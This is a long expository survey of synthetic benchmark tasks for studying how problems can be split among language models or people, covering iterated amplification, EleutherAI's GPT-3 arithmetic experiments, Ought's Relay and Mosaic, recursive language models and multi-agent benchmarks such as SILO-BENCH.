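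Clues can also be too easy to find. Suppose a generator scatters the three courier clues over 300 pages about other matters and then asks in what order the courier visits the bakery, the clinic, the museum and the school. A worker can find all the clues in seconds by searching for these four words, so dividing the pages among workers makes little difference. To test for this, an experimenter can give one worker only the sentences that share a word with the question. If the worker does about as well as with the full text, the generator needs to add irrelevant sentences about the same four places or use different words for them in the clues. Wording can also hint at the answer, so Imel and colleagues had a program check their hidden-profile tasks for hint words.

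A generator that always builds puzzles the same way leaves statistical patterns that solvers can exploit. In HiddenBench, the private facts support the right answer and the shared facts support a wrong one. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose correctly 91.3% of the time when it saw only the private facts, but 5.6% when it saw only the shared ones. A group could therefore do very well by trusting the facts that the fewest members know, without weighing the evidence.

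To expose this shortcut, Imel and colleagues built CrossProfile, a set of 60 decisions in which they varied who knows the helpful, misleading and irrelevant facts while keeping the wording the same. They gave the model facts selected to favour the rarest ones. The model was right at least 90% of the time when the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but at most 40% of the time when this was reversed. Averaged over all arrangements, it scored 64.0% with this selection and 64.5% with a random one.

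bAbI, an older case, is a collection of short simulated stories with questions such as where a person or an object is. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) reports that models answered more than 99% of bAbI's questions correctly. It adds that Kaushik and Lipton had pointed out in 2018 that the data contained biases a model could exploit. A simple test for such biases is to withhold the story or the question and see whether the model still scores above the guessing rate.

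Tamari and colleagues instead tested whether models could combine skills they had learned separately, such as tracking objects and interpreting pronouns in the same story. Accuracy fell by 20–50% for models with general language training and by 50–80% for models without it. Most questions from their new generator could be answered from only one or two sentences of the story, so they had to filter for questions that needed more.

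The format of an answer can hide a model's failure to learn the difficult step. In the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, several arms of equal length lead away from a starting point. A model receives all the links in random order and must write out the arm that leads to a given end point. Only the first point on the arm is difficult to choose, since each later point follows from a single link. Frydenlund (2025) explains in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that standard training goes wrong because the model sees the correct earlier points while it predicts the next one. It therefore learns to look up one link at a time and gets very little practice at the first choice.

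With five arms of five points each, including the start, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest predicts 84% of the points correctly under these conditions. If it has to write the whole path by itself, it is right only 20% of the time, the rate for choosing an arm at random. Experimenters should therefore score complete answers that the model produces without help and compare the result with that rate.

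Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as evidence that training models to predict the next token is not enough to teach them to plan. Frydenlund disputes this because the same kind of model can learn the task on small graphs after small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier points during training. An earlier version of the task was too easy because it shuffled the order of the arms but kept the links within each arm in sequence. The correct first point was always a fixed number of positions before the end point, so a model could find it by counting back, without following any links. Shuffling all the links individually removes this clue, and a model that relied on it will fall back to guessing.

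## What a known answer and exact control let an experiment show

Researchers who write a generator know how it produces each instance, so they can find and remove clues to the answer, such as the order in which links appear. This knowledge also gives synthetic tasks four advantages over natural questions: researchers can score answers exactly, change one source of difficulty at a time, produce new instances that no model has memorised, and trace a failure to its cause.

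Three early projects on splitting questions had these advantages to different degrees. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on tasks with known answers. EleutherAI, an open research group, split arithmetic problems for the language model GPT-3. Ought had people work together on existing exam questions and programming puzzles, over which it had much less control.

### Five tasks for the first amplification experiments

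Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a task without being shown the correct answers. They chose five tasks that a short program can solve, withheld the true answers during amplification, and then used those answers to measure what the model had learned.

Each instance is a list of facts and some questions about them. Its size, N, ranges from 8 to 64. The last column of the table shows how often the researchers called the program that splits the questions.

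| Task | Facts | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where each of N entries points, with no two pointing to the same place | Where do k steps from entry x lead, for k from 2 to 63? | Take half the steps from x, then half from the result, plus one lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | N definitions such as x = 3 or x = f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | Find y, find z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
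| Wildcard search | A table of 64 entries, of which N are 1 or −1 and the rest 0 | What is the sum of the entries whose labels match 0??1?0, where "?" is either digit? | Replace the first "?" with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | N points in about √N separate trees, each with one labelled point | Which label is in the same tree as x? | Find a point on the way from x to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
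| Shortest path | N points and 2N one-way links | How many links lead from x to y? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

Training starts with instances of size 8. The maximum size goes up whenever the model reproduces at least 85% of its training answers. Half of the instances then have the new maximum size, and the rest range from 8 up to that size.

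The splitting program replaces the human overseer. It never receives the whole list of facts, but it can look up a single fact, such as where entry 3 points, and always gets the correct answer immediately. It passes any larger sub-question to the model in training. A second model, the imitator, learns to copy the program's choices so that the researchers don't have to call the program for every question.

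The model in training reads all the facts in an instance. Only the splitting program and the imitator are limited to a small window. The experiment therefore tested whether an overseer with a small window can teach a model that reads all the facts, rather than testing a group of workers with small windows.

To find the first point on a shortest path, the program asks the model that same question, then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both candidates are neighbours of the starting point, it keeps the one the model places closer to the destination. Each round can improve a poor answer a little, even though the program doesn't break the question into smaller or easier ones. If the model's replies contradict each other, the program can return a question mark instead of an answer.

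### Permutation powering, step by step

Alice's eight-entry table from the pointer chasing example is a permutation. Entry 1 leads to 6, then to 3, 8, 2, 7, 4, 5 and back to 1. Suppose the question is where six steps from entry 1 lead. Training consists of four processes, which run at the same time:

1. The splitting program asks the model where three steps from 1 lead, then asks where three steps from that entry lead, and returns the second reply. The researchers store each of its choices.
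2. The imitator trains on the stored choices.
3. The imitator splits new questions in the same way, with the model answering the sub-questions, and the researchers store each question with its final answer.
4. The model trains to give the stored answers directly, without any sub-questions.

At first the model replies at random, so most of the stored answers to six-step questions are wrong. The answers to two-step and three-step questions, however, come from lookups alone, without the model. For three steps from entry 1, the lookups give 6, 3 and 8, so the stored answer is 8. From many such examples, each with its own permutation, the model learns to answer three-step questions in general.

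The stored answers to six-step questions then become correct too. The model outputs 8 for three steps from 1 and 4 for three steps from 8. Once the model has learned to answer six-step questions directly, the imitator can use it to answer thirteen-step questions. Six steps from 1 lead to 4, six steps from 4 lead to 2, and a lookup shows that 2 points to 7. The range roughly doubles at each level, as in pointer doubling, so five levels are enough for up to 63 steps.

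Nobody corrects the stored answers. If the model wrongly answers that three steps from 1 lead to 2, the next sub-question is about three steps from 2, which lead to 5. The model then trains on 5 as the answer for six steps from 1, although the right answer is 4. Each stored answer leaves the training data after about ten uses, so this mistake disappears once the model gets better at three-step questions.

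Mistakes could still build up from level to level, because each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If the model got 99% of 2- and 3-step questions right, its errors were independent, and it learned each level exactly as well as its training answers allowed, it would get about 98% right for 4 to 7 steps, 96% for 8 to 15, 92% for 16 to 31, and 85% for 32 to 63. In the experiment, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly from each level to the next.

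### Scoring against the true answers

Because the true answers were available, the researchers could also train a second model directly on them and compare it with the one trained by amplification. Both models trained on the same five tasks and started with small instances, so the main difference was where the training answers came from. The amplification model learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than the second model. Nobody could run this comparison for a question about economic policy, because there are no true answers for training the second model or scoring either one.

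Even an exact score has to be compared with the score from guessing. In wildcard search with N = 8, only eight of the 64 entries are nonzero. If a pattern matches two entries, their sum is 0 about 77% of the time, so a model that always answers 0 appears to have learned to answer most of these questions. With N = 64, the same guess is right half the time.

A correct answer is also little evidence of how the model reached it. Christiano and colleagues expected that a trained model would generally not follow the steps used to train it. They considered this an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its pieces separately. But Ought's safety argument for factored cognition depends on steps that an overseer can read. A model trained by amplification answers in one go, so a perfect score on these tasks would show that it had learned to answer correctly,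 but not that anyone could follow its reasoning.

### Thousands of calls and millions of examples

The model trained on true answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task. The second figure is far smaller, but the two count different things.

A labelled example is a question with its correct final answer, and the model learns from it directly. A call to the splitting program produces advice on how to handle a question, and only the imitator learns from that advice. The model trained by amplification also learned from a huge number of questions with answers, but it and the imitator produced those answers themselves.

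The size of the training runs gives a rough idea of the number of different questions. Each run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 instances, with 64 or 128 questions per instance by the end. At 64 questions per instance, 100,000 batches contain 320 million questions, or about 32 million different ones if each appears ten times. The true number would be somewhat lower, because early instances were smaller and had fewer questions.

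Amplification therefore reduces the need for outside expertise, but not for training data. If an expert needed a minute for each item, 7,000 decisions about how to split a question would take about 117 hours, while 20 million full answers would take 38 years of nonstop work. The actual difference could be larger or smaller, since a decision and an answer rarely take equally long. Christiano and colleagues expect to need many more decisions for realistic tasks, but they argue that learning to split a question will often remain much easier than learning to answer it.

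The number of calls also excludes the lookups. A fifth of the permutation questions required only two or three steps, and each of these questions took two or three lookups. Over tens of millions of questions, the imitator received millions of correct facts in addition to the 7,000 calls. Looking up a fact in a table takes very little computation and never goes wrong. If the facts came from a hundred-page design document, somebody would have to find and interpret each one, and could make mistakes.

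Amplification also needed about twice as much computation per question. To produce one answer, the researchers ran both the model and the imitator three to ten times. They then trained on the answer about ten times, so producing it took roughly as much computation as learning from it. They generated the answers on a separate machine while training continued, which avoided a longer wait.

### Changing one source of difficulty

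In permutation powering, an experimenter can ask for more steps while keeping the number of entries fixed, which increases only the depth, or add entries while keeping the number of steps fixed. This is rarely possible with natural documents, because a longer chain of reasoning usually comes with more text and different subject matter.

Even here, the two settings affect each other. In a random permutation of N entries, the loop that contains a given entry is equally likely to have any length from 1 to N. After k = 60 steps, a reader is back at the start whenever that length divides 60. With eight entries, six of the eight possible lengths divide 60, so guessing the starting entry is right 75% of the time. With 64 entries, the same guess is right only 19% of the time. Comparing the two sizes at k = 60 therefore changes how often this guess is right as well as the amount of material.

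A carefully chosen control can rule out a specific explanation. EleutherAI used one in *A Preliminary Exploration into Factored Cognition with Language Models*, which describes an attempt to get GPT-3 to solve, in steps, problems that it could not solve directly. The post is undated, but it cannot be older than July 2020, when the group began, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) in *EleutherAI*.

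The task was arithmetic with nested brackets. A generator produced random expressions that alternated between multiplication and addition or subtraction. An expression's depth is the minimum number of operations a solver must carry out one after another. EleutherAI put ten solved problems in each prompt. The direct condition showed only the problems and their answers, while the stepwise condition also showed every intermediate line, such as (2 + 3 × 4) × 5 = (2 + 12) × 5 = 14 × 5 = 70.

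A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so GPT-3 could have benefited simply from writing more. EleutherAI therefore tested a third condition, adding spaces to the direct version until it was as long as the stepwise one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth | Stepwise | Direct | Direct, with added spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
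| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The spaces slightly lowered accuracy, so the extra length does not explain the gain. GPT-3 needed the intermediate results themselves. It would be harder to find a control for a natural question that keeps the length of the steps but removes their content.

Whether splitting helps more or less at greater depth depends on the measure. From depth 1 to depth 3, the stepwise condition's lead over the direct condition shrinks from 51 percentage points to 16, but the ratio of their correct answers grows from about four to almost eleven.

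Other factors changed between the rows along with depth. Deeper expressions are longer, have more brackets and often produce larger numbers, any of which could cause mistakes. An experimenter could separate these factors, for example by choosing numbers that keep the results small or by adding brackets that don't affect the order of operations.

Each stepwise answer also came from a single session in which GPT-3 could see the original problem and every line it had already written. The experiment shows that writing down intermediate results helped, but not that GPT-3 could have passed the problem to a series of workers who each saw only one line.

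### New instances and memorised answers

A generator can produce new problems for every test, but this prevents memorising only if there are enough possible problems. There are about 10⁸⁹ permutations of 64 entries, but only 40,320 of eight.

Eight entries have 40,320 permutations, a small number compared with the amount of training in the amplification experiments. If each instance appeared ten times, a run of 100,000 batches used about 500,000 different draws. If a tenth of those had eight entries, they would cover about 71% of the permutations of that size. A third of the test questions came from instances of size 8, so unless the test permutations were excluded from training, the model had probably seen many of them. Results on larger instances are much better evidence that the model learned a method.

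*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a similar concern about arithmetic, that the model might have memorised the answers. The researchers generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten tasks. To check for memorisation, they searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written both with symbols and in words.

EleutherAI's easiest problems were similar to one of those ten tasks, which combines two operations on one-digit numbers. With digits from 1 to 9, one multiplication, and one addition or subtraction, there are fewer than 6,000 such expressions, counting every order of the operations and position of the brackets. A model trained on much of the public internet may have seen many of them, but GPT-3's low score in the direct condition suggests that any it had seen did not help it much.

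The similarity also allowed a comparison with GPT-3's published score on that task, which was 21.3%. EleutherAI's direct condition at depth 1 gave 15.4%. EleutherAI attributed the difference to having fewer solved problems in the prompt and a slightly harder task, but the comparison cannot separate these explanations because both conditions changed at once. Researchers can check each other's work in this way whenever they have the rules for generating the problems, even if they never use the same problem twice.

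A fresh instance of a well-known task has new numbers but uses the same procedure, and a current language model has probably read many explanations of how to follow a pointer or evaluate an expression. If it splits the instance correctly, it may be applying a familiar method. Success on such instances therefore doesn't show whether workers who each see only a small part of the input could find a suitable method together. A generator could vary the rules as well as the numbers, but its author would still have to think of all the variations beforehand.

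### Tracing arithmetic mistakes

EleutherAI's generator fixed how many steps each solution should have, so a program could check every line and not just the final answer. A response counted as malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or a line the program could not parse, often because of a missing bracket. The share of malformed responses rose from 4.5% at depth 1 to 25.8% at depth 2 and 46.3% at depth 3.

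These figures help separate formatting errors from arithmetic errors. If all malformed responses were wrong, GPT-3 got 69% of the well-formed ones right at depth 1, 53% at depth 2 and 32% at depth 3. Bad formatting would then explain only part of the decline in accuracy.

EleutherAI considered two reasons for the formatting trouble. The steps may have become too complex, since GPT-3 had to copy out the whole remaining expression each time, or ten solved problems may have been too few to make the format clear. An experimenter cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting malformed responses, but could test the first by asking GPT-3 only for the next operation and having a program insert the result.

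The reported rate of wrong steps is harder to interpret. At depth 1, 33.8% of the steps in well-formed responses were wrong. If mistakes were independent, GPT-3 would get a two-step problem right only about 44% of the time, but it got 66.4% right. The mistakes may have clustered in the same responses, for instance because one wrong value made the next line wrong. To find the cause, an experimenter would need to know where the first mistake occurred in each response.

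In a second task, EleutherAI did use separate requests to GPT-3. The generator defined a function f, a function g that uses f twice, and a function h that uses g twice. Solving for h therefore takes seven evaluations, one of h, two of g and four of f. EleutherAI first asked GPT-3 which values it needed, then used further requests to produce those values and a final one to combine them.

| Correct answers | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
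|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 22.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Direct | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

EleutherAI concluded that splitting also works for tasks with a lot of branching. Splitting did score higher at every depth, but fewer than 1% of its answers were right at depth 3, so it was still nearly useless there.

The published sample prompts suggest a possible cause unrelated to splitting. In the prompt that asks GPT-3 to split a question, g(x) depends on f(x + 1) and f(x − 3), but the solved problems below it calculate g(5) from f(3) and f(7) instead of f(6) and f(2). All five solved problems contradict the definitions in this way. The sample prompt for combining values also contains errors. One line gives f(5) as 5, but the calculation then uses the correct value, 44.

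If the prompts in the experiment had the same faults, GPT-3 had to ignore the examples it was given to get the right answer, and the scores are lower than splitting could achieve. Any reader can find these errors with pen and paper because the definitions are complete. Errors in examples of how to judge a legal contract would be much harder to find, and lawyers might disagree about whether they were errors.

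EleutherAI's last experiment used MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, so guessing gives 20%. GPT-3 scored 21.8% without examples, 20.8% with five examples and one step, and 22.5% with five examples and two steps. Neither the examples nor the extra step made a meaningful difference.

Here EleutherAI could only speculate about the cause. The explanations in MathQA are often inconsistent or incomplete, and they leave out some important steps, such as deciding to multiply speed by time to get a distance. No single procedure solves all the problems, either. A group of workers could fail for any of these reasons, or because the arithmetic was too hard. The success with nested brackets does not show that GPT-3 could work out for itself which calculation a problem needed.

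### Relay

Relay was Ought's attempt to find out how people divide up difficult problems when nobody tells them how. Each participant worked on a problem for ten minutes, passed their notes and code to the next participant, and left. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming and have a definite answer.

In its December 2018 progress report, Ought listed 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, or about 47 hours of work. Twenty-five of the problems received at least five attempts, and participants solved four of the 40.

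Exact answers made successes easy to count but did not explain the failures. Ought pointed out that some participants might not have been able to solve these problems even without interruption. Others were still learning how to work in a relay, where it can be better to prepare the problem for the next person than to make as much progress as possible. Participants also had trouble trusting strangers' code, which did sometimes contain bugs.

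To isolate the effect of splitting the work, Ought would have needed to know how often similar people solved the same problems alone in the same total time. If they had solved five out of 40, the relay would have lowered the success rate very little, but if they had solved 35, splitting the work would have been the most likely reason for the failures. Both the amplification and GPT-3 experiments included a condition without splitting, and this comparison helped the researchers interpret the results more than the exact scoring did.

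Synthetic problems would have made it easier to compare solving a puzzle alone with solving it in a relay. Someone who has solved a puzzle alone already knows the answer, so they cannot then join a relay on it, but a generator can produce two instances of equal difficulty, one for each condition. Ought also found that it needed stable teams that could practise together, and such teams use up existing puzzles quickly.

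Practice would not have removed every obstacle. Three approaches seemed to help: planning the next person's turn, writing tests for parts of the solution, and keeping a list that separated tasks ready to start from those that still needed work. Ought did not consider this substantial evidence about which ways of dividing a problem work best. A synthetic task with one obvious way to split it would have provided even less evidence, since participants would not have had to find a strategy.

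### Mosaic

Ought's other app, Mosaic, organised the work as a tree of questions, as Ought had described in its May 2018 talk. A scheduler ensured that no two people worked on the same page and that participants answered sub-questions before the questions that depended on them. In late 2018, Ought used the app in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, many of them from AI research organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

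Ought tried two ways to keep the pieces small. One was a time budget, usually 90 seconds per page, and participants could pass part of it on to a sub-question. The other was a limit on the text that could enter or leave a page, such as 400 characters. The time limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected this made the problems harder than necessary.

A character limit measures more directly what one worker can learn from another. It also resembles the restriction in the theory of pointer chasing, which limits the bits that workers exchange but not how long they think. But a worker limited to 400 characters can still, with enough time, work out an elaborate argument in private, so limiting the text alone does not guarantee that every part of the reasoning is visible.

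The sessions were too short for most of the questions, so participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. A reading question that one person can answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split among participants. Ought thought participants could have solved many or perhaps all of these questions with more time, but the experiments had not yet shown this.

To save time, Ought introduced oracles, participants with full background information and an unlimited budget. The oracles directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative about whether splitting could work, and left the rest to the other participants. For example, if everyone agreed that people could split the question of what a word means, there was little point in spending twenty minutes on it.

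The lookups in the amplification experiments served a similar purpose, but an oracle can reveal much more. A lookup returns one fact from a table whose contents the experimenter knows exactly. An oracle has read the whole passage, so it may use a sentence that the person asking has never seen to interpret another. Its answer can then contain the connection that the group was supposed to find. Someone also has to decide which sub-questions are uninformative, and a mistake could remove the hardest part of the problem from the experiment.

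In a synthetic task, an experimenter can limit an oracle to facts from a given part of the input and use a program to check its replies. It is much harder to tell what information a reply reveals when the input is a reading passage. Ought called its Mosaic and Relay experiments exploratory and tentatively concluded that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It suspected that participants had not yet reached the hardest part. Ought's experiments on splitting up the evaluation of answers ended in late 2019, according to its later post about its forecasting tool Elicit.

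## How language models perform when such tasks are divided among them

Unlike Ought's participants, a language model can attempt the same puzzle repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore give the same puzzle to a model that reads the whole input and to a group of workers with small context windows, then compare their scores. If the group does worse, researchers can rerun parts of its work to find where it went wrong.

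### When splitting beats reading everything

Xu and colleagues write a group's score as the product of a task factor, an aggregator factor and a worker factor. Suppose the reports leave out information worth 10% of the score, the aggregator loses 5% of what remains, and the workers' mistakes reduce the result by a further 20%. The group's score is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68. Perfect workers would raise it to about 0.86, but only a better way of splitting the task could raise it above 0.9.

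To compare a group with a single model, Xu and colleagues convert each factor into a loss, −ln(factor), so that they can add losses instead of multiplying factors. They prove that the group outperforms the single model on long enough inputs if the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length and each additional piece adds at most a fixed amount to the group's loss.

Suppose a single model's loss is 0.0001 times the square of the length in thousands of tokens, and a group's loss is 0.01 for every thousand tokens. At 50,000 tokens, the single model scores 78% and the group 61%. Both score 37% at 100,000 tokens, and at 200,000 the group scores 14% and the single model 2%. Dividing the task eventually gives the higher score, but in this example only when both scores are too low to be useful.

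The measurements only partly support the first condition. In one task, models had to find a number by its rank in a long list, such as the fifth largest. When the list grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss grew 2.6-fold for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.2-fold for GPT-4o mini, but only 1.8-fold for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54% to 33%.

Xu and colleagues then divided inputs of 128,000 tokens into pieces of different sizes. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's scores out of 100. The scores measure accuracy, except for the open questions and the summaries, where they measure overlap with a reference text.

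| Task | Whole text | 64,000-token pieces | 16,000-token pieces | 1,000-token pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 15 | 91 | 100 | 99 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 9 | 39 | 57 | 47 |
| Answer open questions | 56 | 41 | 63 | 44 |
| Answer questions with four choices | 23 | 31 | 26 | 15 |
| Summarise | 19 | 21 | 24 | 16 |
| Name a masked speaker in a dialogue | 18 | 17 | 7 | 4 |

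When the list was split into 16,000-token pieces, Llama found the right number 57% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o reading the whole list. Llama alone scored 55% on a list of 16,000 tokens, so splitting prevented the loss of accuracy on longer lists but didn't make the model better at the task.

Splitting hurt most when the model had to work out which character's name was missing from a script. Xu and colleagues attribute this to connections between distant parts of the dialogue. When they let neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens, the score stayed at 7, so the information the model lacked probably did not lie just across the cuts.

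The low score could also come from a poor aggregator. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the three factors directly, but an experimenter with a synthetic task can. The experimenter can measure the task factor by having a program write perfect reports for every worker and combine them as well as possible. If a model then combines the same reports, any further loss comes from the model as an aggregator.

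Chu and Shen ran a similar check in November 2026. One agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and a model had to report one of them. A compact code fitted the whole table into a 256-token message, so no information was missing, but Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. It also did so under the lower limit when the agent with the table first learned which entry mattered and sent only that one.

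### Recursive language models

In Xu and colleagues' system, the workers always receive consecutive pieces of the text. Zhang and colleagues instead let a model choose the split and write it as a program, in a system they call a recursive language model. Suppose the question is which label is most common among 2,000 short texts. The system could proceed as follows:

1. A Python session stores the whole input as a variable. The root model, which has to answer the question, sees only the question, the input's length and a short extract.
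2. The root model writes code that prints a few entries, to learn how the input is formatted. The session cuts off long printouts so that they don't fill the model's context window.
3. The root model writes a loop that cuts the input into slices and calls a language model to label the entries in each slice.
4. The program stores the replies in another variable and counts the labels.
5. The root model looks at the result and either writes more code or declares a variable to be the final answer.

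The root model can start thousands of calls with a few lines of code because it writes a loop instead of writing each request separately. The program can also combine many replies into an answer longer than the model itself could write.

With one level of calls, the called models only read what they receive and reply, but with two or more levels they can write code and make their own calls. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on part of OOLONG and on OOLONG-Pairs, using GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls.

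| System | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code and up to two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Code and up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The runs without calls separate the effect of code from that of delegation. On OOLONG, code alone lowered the score by 8 points. Without calls, models tend to label entries by keywords, which is less accurate than reading them. Adding one level of calls then raised the score by 20 points, so the whole gain came from delegation.

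On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain from the plain model to the model with one level of calls. Once a program has even a rough label for every entry, it can check all the pairs and write out the long list of matches. GPT-5's score of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence about whether it understood the entries.

The test used only 50 OOLONG questions, so the difference between 56.0 and 58.0 is one question. The rise from 58.0 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs is much larger, but it is based on only 20 questions.

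One level of calls raised the average cost of an OOLONG question from $0.14 to $0.43 and of an OOLONG-Pairs question from $0.16 to $0.33. Costs varied widely because a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer were very expensive.

In principle, recursion can make up for a very small context window. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that models that can call copies of themselves, each with a window of size S, can solve any problem that takes a number of steps at most exponential in S. A standard model that writes everything in one sequence would need an exponentially long context for the same problems. Each caller only has to keep track of its own place in the work, because it can discard the details of a call once it has the answer.

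The proof shows what such models can compute but doesn't address how reliably real models do it. If a solution takes 1,000 calls and each is independently right 99.9% of the time, all of them are right only about 37% of the time.

### Where recursion made models worse

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model. Its OOLONG score rose from 36.0 to 48.0 with one level of calls, but was only 26.0 with two levels and 32.0 with three. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its programs, and when the models it called also wrote programs, their errors corrupted the results they returned. It tended to make thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

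In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Wang repeated part of the experiment with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In the needle task, a model must find a single item planted in a long text.

| System | DeepSeek, needle | Kimi, needle | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| One level of calls | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
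| Two levels of calls | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 doesn't show that recursion helped it count, although Wang treats it as a success for recursion. According to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek had found the answers when it read the whole input, but it wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format.

Kimi's drop is more informative. Kimi already did well on these inputs, which had at most about 65,000 tokens, so splitting the task could help little and introduced new ways to fail. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, rather than the answer itself. Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drop from 86.6 to 60.0 represents more than five questions, and the drop from 60.0 to 55.0 only one.

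On the needle task, DeepSeek with two levels of calls sometimes gave answers unrelated to the text. Asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, it listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with one level of calls and 344.5 with two. Part of this delay is avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues' software made the calls one after another instead of in parallel.

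### When a program can solve the task alone

A model that can run code can solve many synthetic tasks alone. Following twenty pointers takes a two-line loop, and computing the parity of a million bits takes one line. A task generator has to calculate or check its answers with a program, and a model can often write a similar one. A perfect score would then show that the model can program, but not that workers with small context windows can combine information from their separate parts of the input.

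Shortcuts are harder to use in OOLONG because labeling a text generally requires reading it, but keyword rules can still label some texts correctly. For instance, a question that starts with "where" is usually about a place. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes similar shortcuts for the transcripts in OOLONG-real. A single agent whose context window is too small for a transcript has to search for certain words or print selected passages, whereas an agent that can call others can have them read every passage.

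*Recursive Agent Harnesses* compares these approaches on 199 OOLONG-synth questions, using GPT-5 for each. Reading the whole input scored 59.2%, a recursive language model scored 64.4%, and a coding agent that relied largely on text searches scored 71.8%. Agents that could write code and start further agents with the same tools scored 81.4%, or 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5.

The coding agent's score means a group could get most of these points without reading the entries closely. The extra ten points are better evidence for delegation, although the agents doing the delegated work could use text searches too. GPT-5's scores in this design also fell as inputs got longer, from at least 93% at up to 16,000 tokens to 67% at 4 million. Each length had only about 15 questions.

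A program can also take over just the aggregation. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify each relevant record, while a separate mechanism tracked how many distinct records the model had found. The mechanism uses HyperLogLog. Like the random scores in the earlier example of counting distinct numbers, HyperLogLog estimates the count from short summaries that a program can merge. Each summary takes up two kilobytes, however long the text is.

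On 3,969 questions that required such a count and some further reasoning, the open model Gemma 4 was right 99.2% of the time with this summary and 100% with exact counts. On a set of 174 questions, the method scored 56 points higher than Gemma did when reading the whole text. It scored 99.3% on a selection of 1,200 OOLONG-synth questions.

The models that Bertsch and colleagues tested also had more trouble keeping count than labelling, and an ordinary program can keep count for them. But Song and colleagues themselves chose the summary and how to merge it, so their result shows how well a model can do its part of a task that has been divided well, but not whether the model would have found a good way to divide it.

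### Silo-Bench

Without a program to combine the results, agents have to organise the work by exchanging messages. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 30 tasks among groups of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent receives an equal share of the data and decides for itself what to send and to whom. The tasks fall into three classes of ten, according to how much communication they require.

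- In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number or the most common item, each agent can send one short report to a collector.
- In neighbour tasks, such as calculating running totals, each agent mainly needs information from the agents before and after it.
- In all-to-all tasks, such as sorting or determining whether a graph is connected, any agent may need data from any other.

The experiment tested three open models at six group sizes. The agents communicated by messaging individuals, broadcasting to everyone or writing to shared files. Each of the 54 combinations of model, group size and communication method covered 30 tasks, for 1,620 runs in total. The success rate is the percentage of agents that submitted the correct answer.

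| Model | Aggregation | Neighbour | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.0 | 35.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, but no group of 50 or 100 DeepSeek agents solved an all-to-all task. Even on aggregation tasks, the model's success rate fell from 85.0% with two agents to 40.6% with 100.

Liu and colleagues argue that agents collect the information they need but fail to combine it. One piece of evidence is a second score that gives credit for answers that are partly right or close to the truth. DeepSeek averaged 88.0% on this score for aggregation tasks, 26 points above its success rate. The gap is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that missed a few reports can also get close to the correct total.

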